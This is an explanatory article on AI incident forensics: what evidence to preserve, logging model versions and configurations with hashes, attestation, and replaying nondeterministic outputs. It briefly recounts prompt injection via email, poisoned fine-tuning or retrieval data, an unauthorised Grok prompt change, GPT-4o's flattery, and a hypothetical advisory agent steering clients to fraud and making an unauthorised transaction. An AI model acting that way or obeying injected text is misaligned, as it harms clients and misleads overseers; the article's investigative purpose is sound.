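# Preserving model versions, activations and training data for later forensic analysis

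## What investigators need after an AI system fails, and how fast it disappears

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after it has caused harm. An investigator tries to establish what the system did, why, and whether the fault lay with the company that trained the model, the company that deployed it, or an outsider who tampered with the system. The term is also used for a separate subject, the use of AI to sift ordinary digital evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines the field more narrowly, as work that begins after an incident, must produce findings that withstand challenge in court or before a regulator, and is rarely done with access to the whole system.

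The evidence investigators need is easy to lose. Developers keep changing models after release, deployers edit the instructions and documents they give the models, and most of a model's intermediate results are gone before anyone reads its answer. Knowing what goes into an output helps in deciding what to save.

### From context window to output

A large language model consists of an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and weights, the numbers used in those calculations. Training sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, involves running billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on data chosen for a purpose, or with rewards for good answers. Throughout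 training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and one of these becomes the model that customers use. The training data is not included with the model, and nobody can tell which examples produced a given behaviour just by reading the weights, so an investigator who suspects the data needs access to it.

When a user sends a question, software first assembles a context window, the full sequence of tokens (integers that each stand for a word or part of one) that the model will process. The context window usually holds much more than the user typed. OpenAI's developer guide lists the parts in order: a hidden system message with OpenAI's own instructions, definitions of the available tools, the application developer's instructions, and the conversation so far with any tool calls and results. The application developer does not see the hidden system message, and changing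 a setting such as the model's reasoning effort can rewrite it.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the weights transform the vectors, and a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token (usually with some randomness), appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred passes through the model.

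A model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, can contain information that never reaches the output, and researchers can sometimes decode them. One technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final decoding step directly to vectors from an early layer, which gives a rough reading of the word the model is heading towards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of the concept "cat" emerging before the final layer. Activations might therefore show investigators what a model was computing when it gave a harmful answer.

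Some activations remain stored after the forward pass that produced them. For every token, each attention layer computes a "key" and a "value" that later tokens use. Recomputing these for each new token would waste a lot of work, so the serving software keeps them in a key-value cache. Providers also keep the cache between requests so that a second request that opens with the same text can skip the repeated part. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, with an hour available at a higher price. OpenAI sets a minimum of 30 minutes on its newer models and sells a 12-hour minimum, though these figures govern the discount and do not guarantee that the stored values get reused. On its older models, a cache entry typically lasts five to ten minutes without use, or up to 24 hours under an extended setting.

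The same weights can behave quite differently under a different configuration. The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes an output: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), sampling settings, content filters, tools and serving software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An agent adds a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search or a payment. The surrounding software carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, and then the model runs again.

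### A financial adviser that goes wrong

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a hypothetical case. A regulated financial advisory firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store (a searchable collection of documents from which software copies relevant passages into the context window), each customer's interaction history, and a tool that executes transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction.

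Five causes are plausible. Somebody may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, corrupted an entry in the retrieval store, or injected instructions through text that the assistant processed. The provider may have updated the model, or the permissions on the transaction tool may have been too weak. The first four look the same to a client.

The context windows of the affected conversations are the best place to start. If an attacker hid instructions in a client's message or a web page, the instructions are there word for word, at the point where they entered. A corrupted retrieval entry turns up in the context window too, as one passage among the others that the software fetched. To confirm it, an investigator needs dated copies of the retrieval store, which show when the entry changed and allow a useful comparison: did the assistant also steer clients whose questions never pulled that entry up?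 (The two causes can coincide, since a retrieval entry can itself carry the injected instruction.)

If the context windows look clean, the investigator checks the weights next. A record of which model version served each conversation shows whether the steering began with an update. Running the old and new checkpoints on the same saved context windows shows whether the update caused it. If it did, the investigator has to examine the fine-tuning data to tell deliberate poisoning from a well-meant change with a bad side effect. Even then, a careful attacker's examples may be hard to spot.

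Weak tool permissions can explain the unauthorised transaction but not the weeks of bad advice before it, so the incident may well have two causes. To test the permissions explanation, investigators need the record of tool calls and the permission settings in force at the time. At the end of Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case, the firm finds that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. This rules out a crashed check, but the configuration could still have been too permissive from the start, so someone has to read the settings to find out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want investigators to keep considering the null hypothesis that there was no attack and a model working as built produced a harmful output.

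Several of these causes have already occurred outside hypothetical cases. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, collect examples:

- On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering.
- In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
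- Security testers got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to give up sensitive user information by placing malicious instructions in an email.

The Grok case adds an altered system prompt to the list of five causes. It could produce the same steering, and a dated copy of the prompt would expose it. The GPT-4o case is more discouraging for forensics because it shows that good preservation makes an explanation possible but doesn't guarantee one. OpenAI owned the model and had run the training itself, yet its explanation was still a hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have tipped the model into flattery when combined.

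*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what evidence a real agent leaves behind. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and calls a provider's model. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, had it perform a series of actions, copied the disk after each one and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The richest source of evidence was the session transcript, which holds the messages, the tool calls with their results, and whatever reasoning text the provider returned. For current flagship models such as Claude and Gemini, that text was a summary of the reasoning rather than the full version. The assembled context window, which an investigator of the advice agent would ask for first, was not on the disk. Gruber and Hilgert could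 approximate it from the transcript and copies of the agent's memory files, but the transcript did not record edits that the user made to those files outside the agent.

### The order of volatility

Investigators of ordinary computers have long ranked evidence by how fast it decays. In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227), Brezinski and Killalea (2002) told system administrators to collect the most volatile evidence first and gave a sample order: processor registers and cache; memory and tables such as the list of running processes; temporary files; disk; remote logs; the physical configuration and network layout; and archival media. Just as important are their rules that administrators should collect evidence before analysing it and should not shut the machine down until collection is complete. For the advice agent, the equivalent mistakes would be to restart the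 agent software, clean up the retrieval store or install a patched model, all of which a responsible firm would want to do at once.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt the idea to AI systems. Their nine-step order follows the stages of running and training a model, whereas the older order followed storage media. The table lists the steps from most to least volatile, with the questions investigators could use each to answer in the case of the financial adviser.

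| Artifact | Question it answers | How quickly it is lost | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory: activations, key-value cache | What was the model computing when it recommended the product? | Within or between requests; cached keys and values can last minutes to hours | Provider |
| 2. Assembled context window | Did the model receive an injected instruction or a corrupted passage? | With the request, unless someone logs it | Firm, for the parts it supplied; provider, for the whole |
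| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | What exactly did the assistant send to the transaction tool? | At once, unless capture is already running | Firm, for its own tools; provider, for its side of the connection |
| 4. Host memory and the running state of the agent software | What was the agent in the middle of doing? | On restart, or when new data overwrites it | Whoever runs the machine |
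| 5. Serving and inference logs | Which model version handled the request, and when? | By retention setting; 24 hours for OpenClaw's runtime logs | Firm and provider, each for its own systems |
| 6. Retrieval store | Did somebody corrupt an entry, and when? | With each edit or re-indexing | Firm |
| 7. Agent traces and agent memory | Which tools did the agent call, and did the policy checks pass? | By software and setting, if they exist at all | Firm |
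| 8. Checkpoints and weights | Did an update change the behaviour? | Slowly, unless the provider deletes them | Provider |
| 9. Training data, pipeline and lineage | Did poisoned examples teach the behaviour? | Slowest of all | Original developer |

Retention settings can change this order. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours but keeps a session's transcript even after the user deletes the session, because deletion only renames the file. By default, entries in its register of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for subtasks) can disappear an hour after they are created, well before the logs, although the order places agent traces two steps below logs. And where a provider holds a key-value cache for hours without storing prompts, the cache lasts longer than the text that produced it. The nine steps are therefore a reasonable default for an unfamiliar system, but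 an organisation that knows its own deletion schedules should base its order on those schedules.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider recovery from accelerator memory, at the top of the list, "largely aspirational" with current tools unless somebody instrumented the system before the incident. Work on small systems has progressed further than that suggests. In *AI Psychiatry* (2024), Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues recovered 30 models from images of main memory and graphics-processor memory and ran them again. These models were for standard research datasets such as CIFAR-10 (small pictures) and IMDB (film reviews), and were much smaller than a commercial language model.

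In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues studied language models that run entirely on a phone. They found that when a user deletes a conversation, the app discards its pointer to the key-value cache but leaves the values in memory until a new conversation overwrites them. Across 60 set-ups covering ten Android apps, their tool recovered every token and every cached key and value within the active context window, plus about a third of the older material that had already left the window. They could then load the recovered state into a new session and question the model about the deleted conversation.

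This worked because the phone was still running the app and had a single user. A chip in a data centre serves many customers and reuses its memory constantly, so an investigator who arrives a week after the unauthorised transaction should expect to find nothing there. (Whether anyone has to capture activations live, or can recompute them afterwards from saved weights and inputs, is a separate question.)

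### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

The last column of the table matters at least as much as the third. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can reach, and they distinguish three levels:

- White-box access covers the model's internals and origins: weights, checkpoints, training configuration, and the training and fine-tuning data.
- Grey-box access covers the deployment around the model: logs, prompts, the retrieval store, records of tool calls and the agent's configuration, without the weights or the training data.
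- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs, timing and other behaviour visible from outside.

The levels describe which artifacts an investigator has, not their job title, and real access often doesn't fit any level exactly. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompts. In the running example, though, each party fits a level. The provider has white-box access. The firm has grey-box access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common level in practice and the one at which someone most often first notices an incident. An outside regulator starts with black-box access and whatever the firm chooses to hand over.

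The three reach different conclusions about the same events. The provider uses training data attribution, which estimates which training examples contributed to a behaviour, and links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm can show that the suspicious retrieval entry does not reproduce the steering by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding about how the deployment behaved. The regulator doesn't have the model, so it has to build a surrogate that imitates the original's answers. It can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but it can't tell whether the weights or the inputs caused it, and its confidence is low.

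These grades deserve some suspicion, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun wrote the case and chose its answer. They warn that attribution and other white-box methods give indications of a cause, not automatic proof, and are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce on large models. They also state that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow across a body of real investigations. The order of volatility and the access levels are therefore best used as a checklist. Nobody knows how often real investigations fail because a given artifact is missing.

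Their most useful observation is that the evidence that lasts is often evidence the harmed party cannot reach. This follows from who stores what, so it holds up without such a test. The firm could in principle log the prompts it sends, the passages it retrieves and the calls to its own tools, but only if it set up the logging before anything went wrong. The weights and the training data will probably still exist months later, and they are often the best evidence on whether somebody poisoned the model. The provider holds both, and in this case it would be embarrassed if the fine-tuning data turned out to be poisoned. The firm's clients have even less evidence, little more than their own side of the conversation.

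No standard procedure requires a provider to disclose such evidence to an outside investigator, or even helps it do so, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise asking early, before an update changes the model. In their example, a regulator preserves the transcripts and the version names that the firm reported, then learns that the provider has already changed the model.

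## Recording which version and settings produced an output

The version name that the regulator saved in the running example is only a label, and the provider can attach it to something else. Providers commonly offer an alias, a short name meant to refer to whichever release is current, alongside dated snapshot names that indicate a fixed model. For example, OpenAI's "gpt-4o" is an alias, and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is a snapshot. If the firm's software requests an alias, the model can change without any action by the firm. The firm should therefore request a snapshot and log both the name it requested and the name returned with the response.

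Even a snapshot name doesn't fully identify the system behind it, and customers have no practical way to check that the system has stayed the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how often it changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and tracked the probabilities for the first token of the answer. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download, and none involved the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The 37 changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and the method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware.

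### What can change behind the name

The provider controls several things behind a model's name that can affect its output. It can fine-tune the model further or route requests between different models or groups of servers. It can also quantize the weights, which means rounding each number to fewer bits to save memory, and this slightly alters every calculation. The provider also controls the serving code (including the routine that picks the next token), the hidden system message, and the filters that may block or rewrite text before or after the model runs.

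The firm controls other layers: its system prompt, the retrieval store, the tools and whatever the assistant remembers about each customer. Because of that memory, the context window can differ considerably between two customers who ask the same question in the same minute. A tool's output can also change without the firm editing the tool, if the service behind it starts to return different data.

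A firm that buys access through a reseller may also not know whether it is getting the model the reseller advertises. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. Nearly 46% of the endpoints they evaluated failed a check of the model's identity.

### Changed settings at Anthropic and xAI

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of erratic answers. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in its serving infrastructure. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of the company's account, gives the sequence:

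- From August 5, routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made it much worse.
- From August 25, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.
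- Also on August 25, engineers deployed new code for choosing the next token. It exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. An earlier workaround for a precision problem (some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit) had been hiding the fault.

The routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells the same model, the peak was 0.18%, so an investigator who re-ran the prompt from a complaint there would very likely have found nothing wrong. The token-selection bug was even harder to diagnose because the same prompt could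 work on one request and fail on the next.

A log containing only the model's name would have been useless here. Anthropic acknowledged in its status record, *Model output quality* (2025), that detailed user reports helped it isolate the bugs. But its engineers had trouble examining the faulty conversations because privacy controls limit their access, particularly to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). The engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent infrastructure changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately saw the link. Anthropic presumably had routing logs, since it could later calculate what share of requests went to the wrong servers. Attaching the server group to each complaint would probably have exposed the pattern much sooner.

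Early notices from a provider can also be incomplete. The status record listed two bugs on September 9, but the full account on September 17 described three.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, describes a second episode at the company, this one involving three changes to Claude Code's settings. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20. Anthropic did not report what share of traffic was affected, but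 said that customers who used the models directly through its programming interface (API) saw no effect.

Engineers found the damage from the system prompt by removing lines one at a time and re-running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. This method requires the exact prompt. The reasoning bug took over a week to confirm, partly because two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment on internal servers, hid it from the people trying to reproduce it. An investigator who replays an incident on a slightly different build can run into the same problem. InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo, working outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and showed that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Her files were good evidence that behaviour had changed, but they could not have revealed all of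 the causes, because some lay in Anthropic's code and settings.

xAI's case involved a single piece of text. The statement quoted by VentureBeat dates the unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's bot on X to about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14, 2025. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made it got around the company's review process, and xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February. Chauvin and colleagues count three such incidents in 2025, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

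xAI did not publish how many answers the May change affected or which records its investigators used. The precise time suggests that they had a dated history of the prompt. What outsiders lacked was a link from individual answers to that history. Grok also made comments questioning the Holocaust death toll, and when The Decoder (2025) reported on them, xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. If each answer had carried an identifier for its prompt, xAI could have checked at once whether the altered prompt was in force. The company did begin to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so anyone can now read the changes, but publication alone doesn't prove which version produced a particular answer.

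### A record for one output

In *Agent Incident Forensics*, a guide for engineers, Pan recommends that whenever a model produces an output, everything it was conditioned on should be saved. The most important item is the prompt as the model received it. Agent software often shortens or summarises a long conversation to fit the model's context window, so replaying the full transcript can give the model text it didn't see the first time. Pan therefore recommends saving the exact bytes sent to the provider.

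The record of a request has to include its settings, as the Claude Code bug shows. Each faulty request included a setting that made Anthropic's API discard all but the latest block of reasoning. A log of only the messages could therefore have contained reasoning that the model never received.

The table shows a possible record for one answer from the financial adviser. The sizes are estimates that assume a context window of 8,000 tokens at four bytes each, five retrieved passages and two tool calls. Most fields hold a 32-byte hash, a short identifier computed from the content, and the content itself is stored elsewhere.

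| Field | Example | Size in record | Content stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number and time | March 11, 2026, 14:23:09.412 UTC | 24 bytes | None |
| Customer and conversation | Two internal numbers | 32 bytes | None |
| Provider's request number | Copied from the response | 36 bytes | None |
| Model name, requested and returned | An alias and a dated snapshot | 60 bytes | None |
| Request settings | Temperature 0.2, medium reasoning effort, history options | 32 bytes | 200 bytes, reused |
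| Firm's system prompt | "Recommend only approved products" and so on | 32 bytes | 4 KB, reused |
| Tool definitions and permissions | Transactions above a limit need approval | 32 bytes | 3 KB, reused |
| Firm's filters | List of banned products | 32 bytes | 1 KB, reused |
| Agent software | The exact build | 32 bytes | Hundreds of MB, reused |
| Retrieval store | The version in force that day | 32 bytes | Gigabytes, reused until the next edit |
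| Retrieved passages | Five, one of them about the fraudulent product | 160 bytes | 20 KB |
| Customer memory | "Wants higher returns" | 32 bytes | 1 KB |
| Context window as sent | Prompt, tools, passages, memory, conversation | 32 bytes | 32 KB |
| Tool calls and results | A product lookup and a transaction | 64 bytes | 2 KB |
| Output | The recommendation | 32 bytes | 2 KB |
| Weights (provider) | The checkpoint actually loaded | 32 bytes | Often hundreds of GB, reused |
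| Serving software and number format (provider) | The exact build, 16-bit | 32 bytes | Gigabytes, reused |
| Chip type and server group (provider) | TPU, long-context group | 20 bytes | None |
| Hidden message and filters (provider) | The versions in force | 32 bytes | A few KB, reused |
| Random seed (provider) | One number | 8 bytes | None |
| Hash of the configuration fields | Same for all answers with the same set-up | 32 bytes | None |
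| Hash of the whole record | Different for every answer | 32 bytes | None |

This record takes up 852 bytes. A million of them take up less than a gigabyte, and the context windows, tool results and outputs add about 36 GB before compression. The context windows already include the retrieved passages. Storing this much data is cheap, so cost is a poor reason not to keep the record, though privacy may be a better one.

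After an incident, the firm can sort its records by each field and look for whatever changed when the steering began, such as a retrieved passage or the weights. If several things changed at once, as they did at Anthropic on August 25, sorting can't isolate the cause, and the investigator has to test each change separately by replay. The customer number also matters because ordinary logs, Pan warns, can be searched by time and request but not by the person affected.

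### One hash for the whole set

The usual function for these hashes is SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, normally written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Constructing two different files that share a hash is not feasible.

A hash is a better identifier for a prompt than a version name. As Pan points out, a colleague can fix a typo in "prompt-v3.1" and republish it under the same name, leaving the old logs pointing to the wrong text. If the firm files each prompt under its hash, an edited prompt automatically gets a new identifier, and the firm needs only one copy of each version however many answers use it.

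One hash can also cover the whole configuration. If h₁, h₂, …, hₙ are the hashes of the n components, the software joins them in a fixed order and hashes the result:

H = SHA-256(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

Changing any component changes H, so two answers with the same H came from the same configuration. If two answers have different H values, comparing their component hashes shows which components differ. The record has two summary hashes because a hash that included the time or the output would be unique to each answer and couldn't be used to group answers by configuration.

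Hashing has three pitfalls. Software can write identical settings with different spacing or in a different order, which gives different hashes, so Guan's design first converts them to a standard form. Anyone who sees the bare hash of a short value, such as a temperature setting, can hash every plausible value until one matches. Adding random bytes, called a salt, before hashing prevents this. Finally, nobody can turn a hash back into the content. If the firm deletes the prompt and keeps only its hash, it can only check whether a copy found elsewhere matches.

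### What an outside investigator can verify

The firm cannot fill in the rows marked "provider" by itself. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a standard API returns the answer, a model name, token counts (including a count of hidden reasoning tokens), the number of cache hits and the service tier. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues got from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. These probabilities can show that something changed, but none of the returned fields identifies the weights, the hidden message or the server group.

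Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing capability "model version attestation", which they define as a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. Without this link, a regulator who tests the model today has to take the provider's word that it is the same model that gave the advice in March.

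A signed receipt is the simplest approach. In Guan's design, the client's software asks for a receipt and supplies a random number. The issuer, normally the provider, hashes the request together with that number, hashes the response separately, and signs both hashes together. When an answer arrives in pieces, each piece's hash feeds into the next, so a missing or reordered piece can be detected. The receipt proves which answer the issuer returned to which request, but Guan states that it does not prove which weights ran or that no hidden prompt existed.

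A provider could add hashes of its weights and serving software to such a receipt. Song objects that the signature would still come from the party under suspicion, which is a valid objection if the worry is deliberate deception. The receipt would still be useful in a forensic investigation, because the provider would have to commit to an account before it knew that the answer mattered and could not quietly revise it afterwards. In cases like Anthropic's bugs, where nobody was trying to deceive anyone, an accurate receipt would have been enough, provided that the software computed the hashes from what it had loaded and did not copy them from a settings file.

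Special hardware can remove some of the need for trust. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes running the model inside a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the computer's operator. The server software hashes the weights as it loads them and binds the hash into evidence from the hardware. An outsider can read the server's open-source code, confirm from the evidence that this code was running, and so trust the weights hash without seeing the weights. The method depends on the provider publishing its server code. Song also points out that it shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses to serve Claude.

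Song's alternative is a mathematical proof. The provider publishes a one-time commitment, similar to a salted hash, to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. After each answer, a background program picks random pieces of the computation and proves that they match the commitment, without revealing any of the computation. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is (1/2)ᵏ. The default is 105 checks in each of three categories. In a lighter mode with 153 checks in total, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than large commercial models, took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

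Song designed the system to catch providers that secretly serve a cheaper model, and its tolerances fit that purpose. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. The unauthorised transaction might depend on a few tokens, such as an account number in a tool call, and Song explicitly leaves such small changes out of scope. Content from other models, such as an external filter, needs its own commitment.

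For now, the firm's most realistic option is probably a contract that requires the provider to log its five fields with each request number and release them after an incident. The regulator would still depend on the provider's honesty, but the provider would at least have made the record before anyone complained.

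## Replaying the incident when the same prompt can give different outputs

With a complete record of the unauthorised transaction, an investigator can load the saved weights, supply the saved context window and see whether the adviser does it again. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that even faithfully preserved evidence may not reproduce on replay, because language models are non-deterministic in practice, meaning the same model and input can give different outputs on different runs. Investigators who don't know where the variation comes from could mistake a harmless difference for tampering, or clear a model because it behaved well the second time.

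### Why the outputs differ

Some of the variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the serving software uses when it picks a token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Above 0, most modern serving programs add a random number to each token's score and take the highest total, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain. If ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number, the software picks the token with the largest value of

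ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed. The same seed and scores always give the same token, so saving the seed removes this source of variation.

The scores themselves also vary, and a seed doesn't help with that. Chips round the result of every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Anything closer to 1 than half that gap, about 0.0039, rounds back to 1. Suppose a chip has to add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

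- If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds back to 1.

With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same total in this example. Most such errors are harmless, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the two answers can become very different.

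Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes changes in the order of addition between runs to batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the routines it runs (called kernels) split up their sums differently depending on how many requests there are. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The paper rejects the common explanation that the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the kernels used for language models give identical results when they run repeatedly on identical data.

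Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured this by using SGLang, an open-source serving program, to give a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The changed answers matter more for most purposes, but an investigator comparing transcripts word for word would have found a mismatch on about 60% of the problems.

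Other customers' requests can also affect an answer through expert routing. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Karvonen and colleagues note that where experts have limited capacity, the choice of experts can depend on the other requests being processed. If the choice changes, different weights process the token, which is a bigger change than a rounding error.

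Outputs can also vary with the hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of an answer to the same question varied by about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, the figures were under 2 points and about 210 tokens. Long reasoning gives small errors more chances to change a token, so reasoning models are likely to be the hardest to replay. Computing with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

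### Making a server repeat itself

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

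The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. It measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, served with vLLM, another open-source program. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version, which is about 60% longer than the default.

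Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a deterministic mode of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% on Qwen3-8B and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be much larger on bigger systems. Xin and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B on four GPUs and found that SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so a provider with spare capacity would see a smaller slowdown.

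Offering determinism only to customers who need it can still slow down other customers' requests. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single deterministic request can force its whole batch through slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test.

Newer methods slow serving far less. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but fixes the choice between them before serving starts, and it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal serving. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to latency. *CoRun* (2026) similarly pads batches to a fixed size, with 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving. If these results carry over to commercial services, performance overhead will be a weak reason not to serve something like a transaction agent deterministically.

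The existing deterministic modes also fail in some cases. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the models' raw scores bit for bit while varying the batch, the way the software split up the prompt, and the use of cached results. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched every time. On Gemma3-4B, the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in every category of test. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* does not list Gemma 3 among the tested models and still describes the feature as beta. Xin and colleagues found that even seeded answers in SGLang's deterministic mode changed whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method. A provider should therefore test a deterministic mode with its own model and mix of traffic before relying on it.

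If deterministic mode was off during the incident, an investigator who switches it on afterwards will get a repeatable answer, but not necessarily the original one. Recreating the original batch would work in principle, since the same set of requests gives the same results. But the provider would need to have saved every other customer's requests and exactly how the server grouped them, which is impractical and would be a serious privacy problem. Even Detent's guarantee holds only for the same model, engine version, hardware and fixed settings, so the provider has to preserve all of these along with the weights.

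### Three ways to replay an answer

An investigator can try to regenerate the answer exactly, feed the recorded answer back through the model, or run the model many times afresh.

Exact regeneration is the most convincing result when it works. If the adviser's 500-token recommendation comes out again token for token, the saved weights, context window and settings are enough to explain it, and the record probably isn't missing anything important. Matching a short output is weaker evidence, since a slightly different model could produce the same one-line tool call. A failed attempt proves very little on an ordinary server. If the original had been the most common of Thinking Machines Lab's 80 answers, a single re-run would have matched it only about 8% of the time, even with nothing wrong with the model or the record.

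Regenerating the output also doesn't identify its cause. To find the cause, the investigator has to change something, for example by removing the passage about the fraudulent product, and see how this affects the output. A single changed answer is not enough, because almost any edit to the prompt can change the wording.

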